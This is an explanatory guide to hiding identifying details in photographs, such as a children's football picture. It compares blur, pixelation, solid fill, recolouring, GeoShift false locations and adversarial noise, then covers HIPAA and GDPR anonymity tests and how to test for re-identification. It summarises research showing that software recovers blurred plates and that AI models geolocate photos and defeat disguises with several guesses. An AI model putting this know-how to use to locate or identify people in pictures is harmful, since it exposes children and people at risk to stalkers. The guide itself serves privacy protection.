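| Solid fill | Every pixel in the region | The size, outline and position of the region | A conspicuous patch |
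| Blur | Fine detail | Colours, rough shapes and often enough to read short text | Little, which is why people like it |
| Pixelation | Any detail smaller than a block | The average colour of each block | A patch of coarse squares |
| Cropping | Everything beyond the new edge | Everything inside it | Part of the scene, and it can't reach a detail in the middle |
| Inpainting | The original pixels, unless the software starts from them | A picture that looks untouched | The picture's truthfulness |
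| Withholding | The whole picture | Other people's pictures of the same event | The picture |

Withholding the picture is the only one of these methods that also protects details nobody has noticed. A family can still publish it later.

Solid fill has two easily avoided weaknesses. A box drawn tightly round a surname shows roughly how long the name is, which may be enough to pick one player from a team sheet of 14, so the box should run well past both ends. Some programs also store a box or crop as a separate layer over the original, so the publisher has to export a flat image and check the exported file.

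### Why software can read blurred text

Pixelation divides the region into blocks and paints each block its average colour. A blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, which mostly spreads information out rather than destroying it. *Privacy Blur*, a paper from Meta's research laboratory (Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2025), points out that a blur computed with full precision never turns two different pictures into the same blurred picture, so in principle nothing is lost. Ordinary image software rounds its results, which loses a little information.

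Whether the information left after blurring is enough to recover the original depends on how many originals are possible. Each character on a plate is one of about 36, in a typeface set by the authorities. A blurred 3 and a blurred 8 may look the same to a person, but software can measure slight differences in their shading. A blur also spreads each character only a short way, so neighbouring characters hardly interfere. The software therefore has to choose among 36 characters seven times, rather than among 78 billion strings of seven characters. House numbers, names in a common font and phone numbers on vans have the same weakness.

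Software can sometimes recover text or recognise objects that have been pixelated or blurred. Hill, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *On the (In)effectiveness of Mosaicing and Blurring as Tools for Document Redaction*, used hidden Markov models, which are statistical models of sequences, to recover pixelated and blurred text of any length. They reported near-perfect recovery for many common fonts and settings. McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov (2016), in *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning*, trained neural networks to recognise handwritten digits, objects and faces through pixelation and through the blur that YouTube used.

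Mahloujifar and colleagues tested 400 pictures of licence plates. They hid each plate in several ways, had software try to undo the hiding, and gave the result to a plate-reading program:

| How they hid the plate | Characters read correctly before the attempt | Characters read correctly after it |
|---|---|---|
| Small blur | 35% | 88% |
| Larger blur | 26% | 60% |
| Pixelation, 16 blocks for the whole plate | 24.6% | 24.6% |
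| One flat colour | 22% | 22% |

The 22 per cent in the last row is the program's score with no information about the plate. The researchers think it scores that high because it learned the fixed pattern of European plates. If errors are independent, software that is 88 per cent accurate per character would get all seven characters right for about 41 per cent of plates. At 60 per cent accuracy it would do so for about 3 per cent, but someone who also knows the make and colour of the car can identify it with one or two characters missing.

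This was a worst case, because the software knew exactly how the researchers had blurred the plates. It can happen in practice, since some datasets come with the code used to blur them.

The pixelation rows make the method look safer than it is, because 16 blocks for an entire plate is much coarser than the mosaic in a typical photo app. The researchers also tried a different attack on house numbers, training a program on labelled digits that they had pixelated in the same way. It recognised 55 per cent of digits with 16 blocks per digit, 24 per cent with four blocks and 20 per cent with one. It would probably also get 20 per cent by always naming the most common digit. The researchers had too few labelled characters to try this on plates.

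Blur hides more when the original could have been almost anything, because there is no short list of possibilities to compare it with, as there is with the 36 letters and digits. *Beyond Semantic Prompts* (2026), published in November, tested several restoration programs on images from an image-generation service that shows some users only blurred previews. The results stayed visibly blurred. DiffBIR, one of the better programs, improved two standard measures of likeness to the original by only 4.4 and 1.8 per cent.

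The strength of a blur also has to match the size of the detail. CAIAMAR, the street-scene system from March 2026, blurs every plate with a radius of 8 pixels. On a plate about 390 pixels wide, which is plausible in a close photograph from a modern phone, that blur is about as small relative to the plate as the small blur in the table. Sharma and colleagues avoided this problem in their Bengaluru traffic pictures by scaling the blur to the plate. Buettner and colleagues fill plates with solid white so that nobody can recover them by combining several video frames, and this is the better rule for any text. A plate has no expression or pose worth preserving, so blurring it instead only makes the picture slightly tidier.

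For hospitals that remove all text from their scans, *From Redaction to Restoration* (2026) proposes storing it in a separate file so the notes are kept. Removing all text also prevents a diagnostic model from learning to rely on the labels instead of the image.

### Recolouring clothes

Blur also fails to hide the red boots, because their colour distinguishes them and blurring leaves it visible. Pixelation has the same problem. *Are You Comfortable Sharing It?* (2026), a study of editing tools for blind people, describes pixelation to them as distorting the shape while most of the colours remain.

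CAIAMAR, built by Aufschläger and colleagues, replaces the whole person instead. A vision-language model describes the person's pose, build and activity, but not the clothes. It picks new clothing colours at random from a list of 20, with one of ten modifiers such as "faded" or "bright". An image generator then paints a new person into the space, guided by a stick-figure outline of the original pose. The developers switched off the usual step that matches the new colours to the old ones, because it would have carried over some of the original outfit.

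They tested this on CUHK03-NP, a standard collection for matching people across cameras, with 700 people in the test. The attacker has 1,400 unedited pictures and searches for the same people among 5,332 edited ones:

| Edit | Right person ranked first | Right person in the first five | Distance from the look of the originals (lower is closer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.4% | 73.1% | |
| FADM, an earlier replacement method | 33.4% | 52.9% | 33.3 |
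| CAIAMAR | 16.9% | 31.0% | 20.4 |
| Blur over the body | 9.4% | 15.1% | 178.5 |
| DeepPrivacy2, an earlier replacement method | 8.6% | 12.7% | 59.7 |

Recolouring and repainting therefore removed nearly three-quarters of the correct first matches. The protection is weaker in the second column, where somebody who looked through five candidates would still find the right person nearly one time in three. The remaining matches probably come from build and pose.

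Blur protected people better than CAIAMAR in this test, but the blurred pictures hardly resembled photographs of people. In the video test, though, software still matched 78.7 per cent of people whom researchers had blurred from head to foot. The results probably differ because of the strength of the blur and the number of candidates, which was 50 in the video test and 700 here. It is hard to judge how well blurring protects people without knowing both.

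CAIAMAR also keeps the appearance of uniformed staff, such as police officers, so that a street scene still makes sense. It might keep a football kit in the same way, leaving a clue to the club.

### What the edits cost in usefulness

Companies that train driving software need to know which way a pedestrian is facing, and blurring the head hides that. In their November 2026 paper on driving data, Buettner and colleagues compared blurring heads with replacing them. Their software fits a three-dimensional body model to each person, works out the direction of the head, and uses an image generator to add a synthetic face at the same angle.

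To measure usefulness, they ran a program that marks 17 body points, such as shoulders, knees and eyes, on the original and the edited pictures, and scored how well the two sets of points agreed:

| Edit to heads, researchers' own recordings | Agreement on all body points | Agreement on head points | Faces matched to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 54.1% | 22.1% | 4.0% |
| Replacement | 79.6% | 69.7% | 6.2% |
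| LDFA, an earlier replacement method | 94.3% | 90.4% | 64.9% |

On PP4AV, the public set of driving images, replacement raised agreement on all body points from 39.9 to 68.3 per cent. The gain depends on knowing which way the head is facing. Without that guidance, agreement on the researchers' own recordings fell to 57.5 per cent.

The score measures agreement with the program's own earlier output, so repeating the program's mistakes would raise it. The last column, which shows how many faces remained recognisable, matters more to the people in the pictures. Replacement left slightly more faces recognisable than blurring did, perhaps because the generator starts from the blurred head and keeps some of its colour and lighting. LDFA looks excellent in the other columns, but its detector missed some faces altogether, and 57.8 per cent of the faces it did replace still matched.

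Covering details does less harm when the images are used for other purposes. *Evaluating the Impact of Data Anonymization on Image Retrieval* (Chen, Eberhardinger and Maucher, 2026) summarises earlier studies in which hiding faces and plates barely affected the detection of vehicles but made software worse at outlining people. Synthetic replacement usually did the least damage, and a mask over the face gave the strongest privacy. When Mahloujifar and colleagues trained an image classifier on pictures with hidden faces, black boxes lowered its accuracy by 0.76 percentage points and blur by 0.87. They call blur the most useful method overall. It was slightly ahead for estimating pose, but no better than black boxes for classifying objects.

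### Pointing to somewhere else

A location is harder to hide than a licence plate because the clues to it are spread over the whole picture. If someone removes the street sign, the church, kerbs and trees still point to the right town. Shi and colleagues studied how models find places and then built GeoShift, a defence that adds evidence for a wrong location.

It works in three stages. A vision-language model first lists the features to keep, such as climate, terrain, vegetation and how built-up the area is, and chooses a distant false location that shares them. It then lists small details that could reveal the real location, mostly signs and lettering, and plans replacements for a few of them to suit the false location. Finally, an image editor makes the changes, about three per picture on average. The plan can also include a watermark naming the false location, too faint for most people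 to notice.

GeoShift cut the number of GeoTrace test pictures that Gemini-3-Flash placed within 1 km from 135 (25.71 per cent) to 20 (3.81 per cent). The median error rose from 9 km to 1,156 km. Protecting a picture cost about six US cents, and locating one cost 17 cents.

Shi and colleagues also compared GeoShift with simpler defences, using GPT-5-mini as the attacker:

| Defence | Placed within 1 km | Placed within 25 km |
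|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 48.4% |
| Faint false watermark alone | 15.6% | 43.6% |
| Removing the telling details | 10.9% | 44.0% |
| Asking an image generator to move the scene | 9.5% | 33.9% |
| GeoShift | 2.5% | 9.1% |

Removing clues stopped the model from identifying the street in about a third of the cases where it had previously done so, but rarely stopped it from identifying the town. This fits the distinction between precise and general clues.

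A rival approach changes nothing that a person would notice. *Adversarial noise* is a pattern of tiny alterations, computed so that a model misreads the picture. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, steer theirs with a freely available geolocation model, altering the picture until that model associates it with a false location, and rely on commercial models being misled in the same way. Their test pictures were everyday photographs from California with people at private addresses:

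| Attacker | Within 1 km, unprotected | Within 1 km, noise added | Within 25 km, unprotected | Within 25 km, noise added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.1% | 2.3% | 59.3% | 33.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19.4% | 2.3% | 56.8% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.2% | 3.0% | 61.1% | 46.4% |

With three earlier kinds of noise, the same three models still placed between 7 and 17 per cent of the pictures within 1 km. The new noise hides the street about as well as GeoShift does but reveals the town much more often, though the comparison is rough because the pictures and models differ. The protection from noise can also be partly undone. When Wang and colleagues ran protected pictures through a program that cleans out such patterns, the share that Claude Opus 4.5 placed within 1 km rose from none to 13 per cent. The share was 23 per cent for the same pictures before any protection. The models tested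 date from 2025, and the noise on a picture that stays online also has to work against every model released later.

### Attackers who know about the edits

Shi and colleagues tested three attackers who know how GeoShift works. One ignores the details and matches the general look of the scene, another discards clues that conflict, and a third gives three guesses instead of one. The third did best. At least one of its guesses fell within 1 km of the true location for 9.02 per cent of the pictures with Gemini-3-Flash and 5.14 per cent with GPT-5-mini. With GPT-5-mini, at least one guess fell within 25 km for 27 per cent of the pictures, three times the figure for a single guess, so an attacker who makes several guesses can identify some of the towns.

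In 65 per cent of the failures, the attacking model detected contradictions between the clues and rejected the edits. In the other 35 per cent, the picture contained something close to a landmark, which small edits could not disguise. Pictures that were harder to disguise also received slightly more edits, so adding more does not solve the problem.

Albums are a greater weakness. If the tool assigns one picture of a garden to Ohio and another picture of the same garden to Poland, anyone who compares them can tell that both locations are false. Shi and colleagues suggest using the same false place for all pictures of a location, but they have not built this. Even if each protected picture has a 3.81 per cent chance of revealing the place, the chance that at least one of ten does so is about 32 per cent, assuming independence.

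The defence also creates a privacy risk, because the tool needs the original picture and its true location. A model running on the user's own computer can plan the edits, and with those edits the attackers still placed 9.33 per cent of pictures within 1 km of their true location. But in the tests, the pictures still went to Google's image editor to be changed. All the attackers were AI models, and a former neighbour who knows the street will still recognise it with a new shop sign.

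### What a convincing edit costs in truthfulness

Shi and colleagues illustrate GeoShift with a photograph of ships in San Diego. The tool renames the *Surprise* as the *Endeavour*, changes "Berkeley" to "Sydney", turns a tall ship "of California" into one "of Australia", swaps the American flag for an Australian one, and adds a hidden mark reading "Sydney, New South Wales 2023-11-15". This is a good disguise for someone hiding from a stalker, but in an archive the photograph would be a forged record with a false date, and search software that reads the hidden mark would file it under Sydney.

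Anyone who sees a black box knows that a publisher has hidden something and can ask what. A seamless edit gives no such warning, and the harm depends on who relies on the picture:

- A newspaper reader takes a news photograph as evidence that the scene looked like that. An editor who covers a protester's house number has held something back, but an editor who changes it has published something false.
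- A court may need a picture to show where somebody was. An altered sign could support a false alibi or destroy a true one, and the person who edited it for privacy may have forgotten by then.
- A researcher may count things in the pictures. Random clothing colours would ruin a study of how many cyclists wear bright jackets. The system that Dinh and Jin built goes further, since it also changes people's apparent race to make them harder to identify. They report that models trained on the rewritten pictures are about as accurate as models trained on the originals, but a sociologist could not use the same pictures to find out who was in the street.

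Adversarial noise is less misleading because people still see the scene as it was, but this also means it doesn't stop a person from recognising the church.

A false location can also put real people at risk. GeoShift picks its false place for its climate, terrain and density, without considering who lives there. If it moves a photograph of a child's front garden to a small village, only one or two children there may be the right age, and an angry former partner who trusts the answer may turn up there. Models also get locations wrong without GeoShift, and Gemini-3-Flash missed by more than 1 km on three-quarters of the unedited pictures. But those errors come with mismatched clues that may make a searcher hesitate, whereas GeoShift is designed to make the wrong answer look well supported. If a decoy is needed, the centre of a large city is safer, because no household there fits the picture.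 Likewise, a blank plate is better than a false one, because an invented number may belong to somebody.

A caption such as "location details altered" is a partial remedy, because it warns readers without revealing the place but also warns an attacker to look for edits. The tests on informed attackers suggest that this would at most raise the share of pictures placed within 1 km from about 4 to 9 per cent. That risk seems acceptable for a newspaper, though cropping or a visible patch would be better still. It may not be acceptable for someone in real danger, and withholding the picture is then safer than publishing it, labelled or not. Whatever they publish, the editor should keep the original in a private place, with a note of what they changed.

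### The football photograph, edited twice

Suppose the parent wants to put the picture in an album that only invited relatives can open and also in a public dataset of sports scenes for training software. The two audiences have almost nothing in common, so the edits differ for nearly every detail.

| Detail | Family album | Public dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | Leave their own child's; cover other children's unless their parents agree | Replace |
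| Car and plate | Crop out | Crop out; if the car has to stay, fill the plate with a solid colour |
| Club and sponsor names, squad numbers | Leave | Fill |
| Street sign | Leave | Fill |
| Church tower | Leave | Crop out, or leave out the picture |
| Red boots | Leave | Replace with the rest of the child |
| Dog | Leave | Crop out |
| Metadata | Remove the GPS position, keep the date | Remove everything |

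The album exists so that relatives can recognise the child, so hiding the boots would defeat its purpose. The parent shouldn't replace any details with false ones either, because in 20 years the family may want to know which pitch it was. The main danger is that a relative passes the picture on. Cropping out the stranger's car at least protects the stranger, who never agreed to be in the picture. If an invited relative is in touch with someone a court has ordered to stay away from the child, these measures aren't enough, and the parent should show the picture in person or not at all.

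The dataset's users have no interest in this particular child or town, so the publisher can remove the details that identify either. Random clothing colours are useful here, unlike in an album, because they make two pictures of the same player harder to link. The whole team's kit has to change together, or the software will learn that teammates wear different shirts. The publisher should also release only one picture from the match and include a map of the edited regions, so that researchers know which pixels are synthetic. If the edits use solid fill, the publisher can release the editing code too, because knowing how a region was painted white does not help anyone recover what was there.

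If the tower fills a quarter of the frame and the players stand in front of it, cropping would ruin the picture and replacing the tower with a fake one would make it inaccurate, so the publisher should leave the picture out. In a dataset of thousands of matches, its absence would make little difference.

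## Judging whether people can still be identified

Covering or replacing details lowers the chance that someone will identify a person in a picture, but the publisher still has to judge whether the remaining chance is small enough. Lawmakers have written two kinds of test for this. A list test specifies which details must be removed. A context test requires the publisher to work out who could identify the person, and how.

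### The American list

The best-known list is part of the privacy rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, which binds healthcare providers, health insurers and the firms that handle records for them. The rule offers two ways to de-identify health information. Under the first, called Safe Harbor, an organisation removes 18 kinds of identifier. The government's online edition of the rule, eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, includes these among them:

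- "Vehicle identifiers and serial numbers, including license plate numbers"
- "All geographic subdivisions smaller than a State"
- "Full face photographic images and any comparable images"
- "Any other unique identifying number, characteristic, or code"

The organisation has to remove these identifiers for patients and for their relatives, employers and household members. It may keep the first three digits of a postal code if more than 20,000 people live in the area that shares them. It must also have no "actual knowledge" that someone could identify a patient from what is left.

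The second way is to have an expert in statistical methods determine that "the risk is very small" that "an anticipated recipient" could identify a patient from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. The expert must document the analysis. In its *Guidance on De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012), the US health department declined to set a numerical threshold for "very small", because data that are safe in one setting may be risky in another. It also warned that both methods leave some risk.

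### The European test

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, which Article 4(1) defines as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Recital 26, in the law's introduction, explains how to judge whether someone is identifiable. A publisher has to consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by itself or anyone else, such as singling a person out. The relevant factors include "the costs of and the amount of time required for identification", current technology and its likely development. If no means of identification is reasonably likely to be used, the information is anonymous and the GDPR doesn't apply.

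The GDPR does not apply to purely household activity, such as a parent sharing pictures in a private family album. In 2003, the EU's Court of Justice held that the equivalent exemption in the GDPR's predecessor did not cover a web page open to everyone.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, applied the test to video in its January 2020 guidelines. A parking camera is outside the GDPR if it captures no number plates and nothing that could identify passers-by. Blurring a recording counts as erasing the personal data only if nobody can recover what the blur hid, so a light blur over a plate would not qualify.

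In *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU considered whose means of identifying people count. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It passed 1,104 of them to the consultancy Deloitte, with a random code in place of each name. Only the agency could match the codes to people.

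The judges rejected the argument that coded data are personal "in all cases and for every person". The comments remained personal data for the agency, but they could be anonymous for Deloitte if it could not undo the coding or identify the writers by cross-checking other information. The case concerned the data protection rules for EU institutions, but the law firm Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that the GDPR has identical definitions, so the ruling applies to the GDPR too.

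The judgment is less helpful to someone who publishes openly. The judges recalled a case about a press release that didn't name its subject, in which the court had checked whether readers could identify the person with the help of the internet. They also confirmed that impersonal data can become personal, even for the organisation that releases them, if the recipients have means reasonably likely to identify someone. A football club that sends edited pictures to a research laboratory under contract can therefore argue that they are anonymous in the laboratory's hands. That argument is weaker if the club puts the same pictures on its website, where neighbours who may recognise the people can see them.

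### The proposed change to the EU definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 4(1) as part of its Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, information would not necessarily be personal data for one organisation merely because another could identify the person. A company that collected street photographs could then have argued more easily that the people in them were anonymous to it.

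In February, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, urged lawmakers to reject the change (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). The supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said it would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data". Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) takes the opposite view. Its contributors had argued that regulators had already stretched the GDPR into a "law of everything" and would read any new exemptions narrowly.

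EU member states agreed their position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They kept the existing definition and added standards for pseudonymisation, which means replacing names with codes (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Members of the European Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to *Data Privacy Ranking* by the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS. Final negotiations can't start until the Parliament has settled its own position, so the existing definition still applies.

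### Both tests on the football photograph

Suppose a sports injury clinic posts the football photograph with every face covered and a caption saying the players are former patients. The caption makes the photograph health information. The table compares what each test requires, first for an American clinic and then for a European one.

| Detail still visible | Safe Harbor | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Plate of a player's family | Must go | Personal data, because some viewers can lawfully find out the keeper's name |
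| Plate of a stranger's car | May stay | Personal data about the stranger |
| Squad number | Must go, as a unique number | Personal data, because anyone with a team sheet can name the child |
| Street sign | Must go | Counts if it helps a likely viewer to identify a child |
| Church tower | Not on the list | Counts if it helps a likely viewer to identify a child |
| Red boots and dog | Must go only if they amount to a unique "characteristic" | Count, because neighbours and relatives are likely viewers |

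The American clinic could remove the sign, the plate and the number and leave the tower, although a model might work out where the picture was taken from the tower alone. The clinic's general awareness that AI can do this would probably not count as actual knowledge, because HHS does not treat familiarity with re-identification research as knowledge about a particular release. The European clinic can't rely on a lack of actual knowledge, because the GDPR test is objective.

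Safe Harbor can also be stricter than the GDPR. A clinic may name Wyoming, which has fewer than 600,000 residents, but not New York City, which has more than eight million. If the players all wear the same kit and nothing distinguishes one from another, the children might not be identifiable under the GDPR even if a very large city is named, but the picture would still fail Safe Harbor.

A list of identifiers is easier to follow and enforce than a context test. An office assistant can check a picture against its 18 items, and two assistants will mostly agree. But the US government wrote the list in 2000 for medical records, which seldom include details such as a pet dog. A context test can cover the dog, but the publisher has to judge whether the neighbours would recognise it.

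Neither test sets a minimum group size for pictures, and British judges have declined to set one for statistics. The case of *Spivack* confirmed that no fixed rule requires an authority to withhold small datasets, according to The Data Brief, from the barristers' chambers 5 Essex. The members of a team of 14 are therefore not identifiable merely because the team is small.

A picture that fails the European test for anonymity may still be legal to publish, but the publisher needs a legal basis, such as the parents' consent, and has to respect the children's rights, including the right to ask for deletion.

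### Whether cheap AI makes more means "reasonably likely"

Because Recital 26 refers to cost, time and technology, cheaper tools should bring more pictures under data protection law. British law keeps the recital's wording, and the UK's Information Commissioner's Office advises in *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* that the cheaper and more feasible a method becomes, the more a publisher should treat it as reasonably likely to be used. The regulator already lists AI chatbots, libraries and the electoral roll among an intruder's likely tools.

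An hour's work, or about $35, was never a disproportionate effort for someone with a reason to locate one photograph. Doing the same for 10,000 photographs would cost $350,000, while unchecked answers from software would cost $1,730. AI therefore changes the legal argument most for large datasets, whose publishers could once say that nobody would go through them picture by picture.

Finding where a photograph was taken doesn't always identify the people in it. HHS points out that linkage also needs a second source that names people. AI can't supply that source if it doesn't exist. For example, if no public record connects a child to a sports pitch, the child may remain unidentified even after software has found the pitch.

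The ICO does not regard an educated guess as a disclosure, even if it turns out to be right. By that standard, software that finds the right neighbourhood for one picture in four produces only guesses unless someone can check its answers. This argument is weaker for photographs than for statistics, because a searcher can often confirm a location by comparing the picture with street-level images.

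Opponents can also cite the Court of Justice of the EU, which does not count a means of identification as reasonably likely to be used if the law forbids identification or if it would take "a disproportionate effort in terms of time, cost and labour". But an AI company's terms of use are not law, and a legal ban does little to stop a stalker.

On balance, a publisher who posts outdoor pictures openly should now assume that someone can work out where they were taken, because the tools are cheap and anyone can use them. Whether a child can then be identified depends on whether something links the child to that place, such as a fixture list, a captioned team photograph or a neighbour's memory. At least one of these exists for most children at a local match.

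### Choosing the searcher

To find out whether the final link exists, the publisher has to test whether a particular kind of searcher could identify someone from the picture. British regulators and the tribunal that hears information rights appeals use the *motivated intruder*, a reasonably competent person who wants to identify someone and has access to the internet, libraries and public documents. The intruder may also question people who know more. The ICO gives investigative journalists, estranged partners and stalkers as examples, and asks publishers to consider what each would already know.

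Three searchers cover most pictures of children:

| Searcher | What they start with | How to imitate them |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger | The picture, its caption, the account that posted it, AI tools | Run location and vision-language models |
| Another parent from the match | Also their own unedited pictures from that afternoon | Run a matching program with same-day pictures |
| A relative | Also knowledge of the boots, the dog and the way the child stands | Ask a relative whom the family trusts |

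Published experiments usually give the searcher less information than a real one would have. Shi and colleagues assume the attacker doesn't have the caption, the user's identity, the posting history or the time of the picture. That is sensible for measuring what the pixels reveal, but a real stranger sees all of these, so the tester should have them too. If the concern is a former partner who knows the county, the tester should also know the county.

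The publisher should define success before the test begins. For a city, success might mean finding the location to within 1 km, but for a village surrounded by farmland, 25 km could be close enough. For matching, it might mean that the right person appears among the first five results, since a patient searcher would check all five.

### Testing before and after editing

The tester should run the same models on the original pictures and the edited ones. Without scores on the originals, a low score after editing could mean that the edits worked or that the models could never have worked out where the pictures were taken.

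Suppose a school tests 200 pictures. The models place 50 of the originals within 1 km and six of the edited ones, all six from among the 50. The school can describe the result in three ways:

- Editing removed 88 per cent of the successful guesses.
- Searchers can still locate 3 per cent of the pictures.
- Editing failed for 12 per cent of the pictures that needed it.

A company selling the editing tool would probably quote the first figure. The second is the most useful for deciding whether to release the set, and the third is the most useful for deciding whether to trust the tool with a picture whose location models can already identify.

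Matching scores also need to be compared with chance. A program choosing among 14 players would be right about 7 per cent of the time by guessing. In Aufschläger and colleagues' test of 700 people, guessing would succeed about once in 700 attempts, so the score of 16.9 per cent after editing was still more than 100 times better than chance. A low score is stronger evidence that people can still be identified when the pool of candidates is large, but a small pool is more realistic when the searcher already has the team sheet.

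A model's answers can vary between runs, so the tester should run each model several times and count a picture as exposed if any run succeeds. The tester also needs tools that don't keep or publish the originals.

### Letting the tester adapt

A defence that does well against a searcher who doesn't expect it can do badly against one who does. The tester should therefore know how the publisher edited the pictures, and be free to make several guesses, compare all the pictures in an album and retrain a matching program on pictures edited in the same way. Allowing three guesses more than doubled the share of GeoShift's disguised pictures that models placed within 1 km.

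Someone other than the editor should try to identify the people in the edited photo or video, because the editor remembers what the edits cover. The tester also needs a fixed budget of time and money, and the report should state it so that others can repeat the test or improve on a result such as "no match in two hours".

### A human attempt

Software misses things that people notice, so at least one person should also try to identify those shown. The ICO allows publishers to run the motivated intruder test themselves or hire an outside organisation, which may know of sources the publisher has overlooked. For a school's match pictures, two sensible testers would be a stranger who can spend an afternoon on it and a parent from another year group who knows the town.

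Each tester should write down a name or a place, how sure they are, and how they worked it out, since their reasoning shows which detail to remove. Confident wrong answers also deserve attention, because a real searcher might act on them.

A real intruder might ask around the neighbourhood, but a tester shouldn't, because showing the picture to neighbours could expose the child. The family should agree to the test beforehand, and the tester should stop at the first correct identification and tell only the publisher. If an American hospital identifies a patient from de-identified information it holds, HHS treats that information as protected again.

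### What no success in 300 attempts means

A test in which every attempt fails doesn't prove that the rate of identification is zero. If each attempt has a probability *p* of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that is still plausible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

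(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call it the *rule of three*.

| Independent attempts, all unsuccessful | Highest plausible rate | People exposed at that rate, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 2,590 |
| 40 | 7.2% | 720 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 300 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

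One success in 300 raises the limit from 1.0 to about 1.6 per cent.

Showing that a risk is very small takes many attempts. As an example of low distinguishability, HHS cites an estimate that year of birth, gender and the first three digits of a postal code single out about 0.04 per cent of Americans. To show that a set of pictures identifies no more than 0.04 per cent of people, a tester would need about 7,500 failed attempts at identification in a row, which is feasible with software but not with human testers.

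The attempts are rarely independent, so the publisher should count scenes instead of frames. Three hundred frames from ten video clips, for example, are closer to ten independent attempts than to 300. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of frames by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of frames per clip and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With 30 frames per clip and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 15.5, so the 300 frames are worth about 19 independent attempts and the highest plausible rate is about 14 per cent.

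Running a model 300 times on the same photograph only measures how much that model's answers vary, and the next model may succeed on its first try. A test can show that a particular picture of a child is unsafe, but repeated failures to identify the child are weak evidence that it is safe.

The limit also applies only to the kinds of searchers that the testers imitated. If strangers with AI tools fail in 300 attempts to identify children, that doesn't show whether a child's aunt could. Results from pictures of city streets are a poor guide to pictures of village gardens.

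### The release decision

The publisher has to consider both the remaining chance of identification and the harm it would do. The ICO doesn't require the risk to be zero, but notes that revealing the address of someone escaping an abusive relationship does far more damage than revealing an average person's. A 1 per cent identification rate may be acceptable for 300 pictures of a fun run but not for three pictures of a women's refuge.

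| Decision | When it fits | What it doesn't solve |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | The likely searchers failed, or identification would do little harm | Searchers and tools that nobody tested |
| Restrict access | Known recipients need details that strangers shouldn't see | Leaks, and recipients who break their word |
| Delay | The danger lies in where someone is now | A home address, a plate or a face |
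| Withhold | One success could put someone in danger | Other people's pictures of the same event |

HIPAA lets a hospital share a *limited data set* for research, public health or its own operations if the recipient signs an agreement. The hospital must remove names, street addresses, plates and full-face images, but may keep the town and postal code. The recipient promises to use safeguards, report any improper use and not identify or contact the people in the data. A sports club could copy these terms to share match pictures with a university while leaving the town's name visible on the shirts.

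An agreement like this also strengthens the European argument that the pictures are anonymous for the recipient, but only if the recipient can't identify the players by other means, as a researcher whose own child plays in the league probably could.

Delaying publication is useful for a holiday picture, which can wait until the family has come home, or for a picture of a training session held at the same pitch every week, which can wait until the team has moved. Newer models will be available by then, so the publisher should test the picture again just before release.

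It would usually do no harm if a neighbour identified the child in the football photograph, because the neighbour already knows that the child plays football. A family with nothing to fear could crop out the car and the dog, check that the other parents agree, and publish. If a court has ordered a relative to stay away from one of the players, the main concern is what that relative could work out from the picture. The parent should then withhold it, even if repeated attempts at identification with software have failed.

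### What to record

HIPAA's expert route requires the methods and results to be in writing, and the ICO requires British publishers to document and justify a decision that information is anonymous. California's health agency, CHHS, offers a form for this, *Appendix A*. Whoever completes it explains why the data are being released and why they fall outside Safe Harbor, then records the result of each step of the assessment.

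For pictures, a short record is enough if it contains:

- the exact file that the publisher released, and a list of the edits;
- who the likely searchers were, and what the testers knew;
- the name and version of each model, the date of the test, and the number of attempts and successes;
- who made the decision, why, and when someone should look at it again.

Aufschläger and colleagues built a street-scene system that logs what it finds and why it treats each item as private, and flags failed cases for a person to review. But the log depends on the model's output, so it won't include details the model failed to detect.

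The publisher should store the record separately from the released pictures and restrict access to it, because anyone who found a file listing the real street, the original plate and the reason for hiding them would not need to work out those details from the pictures.

### When to test again

The ICO recommends a new assessment when a new kind of attack appears, when someone releases data that could be combined with the original, when new recipients gain access, or when the purpose changes. In its example, a public authority answered a researcher's yearly request for statistics about a programme for three years, then refused in the fourth because the programme had fewer participants, a widely reported event had given people a reason to identify them, and more information about them had become public.

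People in an album can also become easier to identify over time. A team may shrink, a player may appear in the news, or another parent may post a captioned picture from an old match. Some American experts deal with this by certifying data for a limited period. A club that keeps adding pictures could repeat the test at the end of each season and whenever a much stronger model comes out.

After a later test, the publisher can change only what it still controls. The ICO warns that it is "almost impossible" to retract public data once people in it turn out to be identifiable. Visitors may have saved the picture, search engines may have stored it, and a company may have added it to a training collection. European law gives people a right to erasure, but the club can't delete copies from phones it doesn't know about. If a later test shows that someone in a picture can be identified, the club can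 take it down, ask sites known to have copies to do the same, warn the family and remove the same detail from pictures it hasn't yet released.
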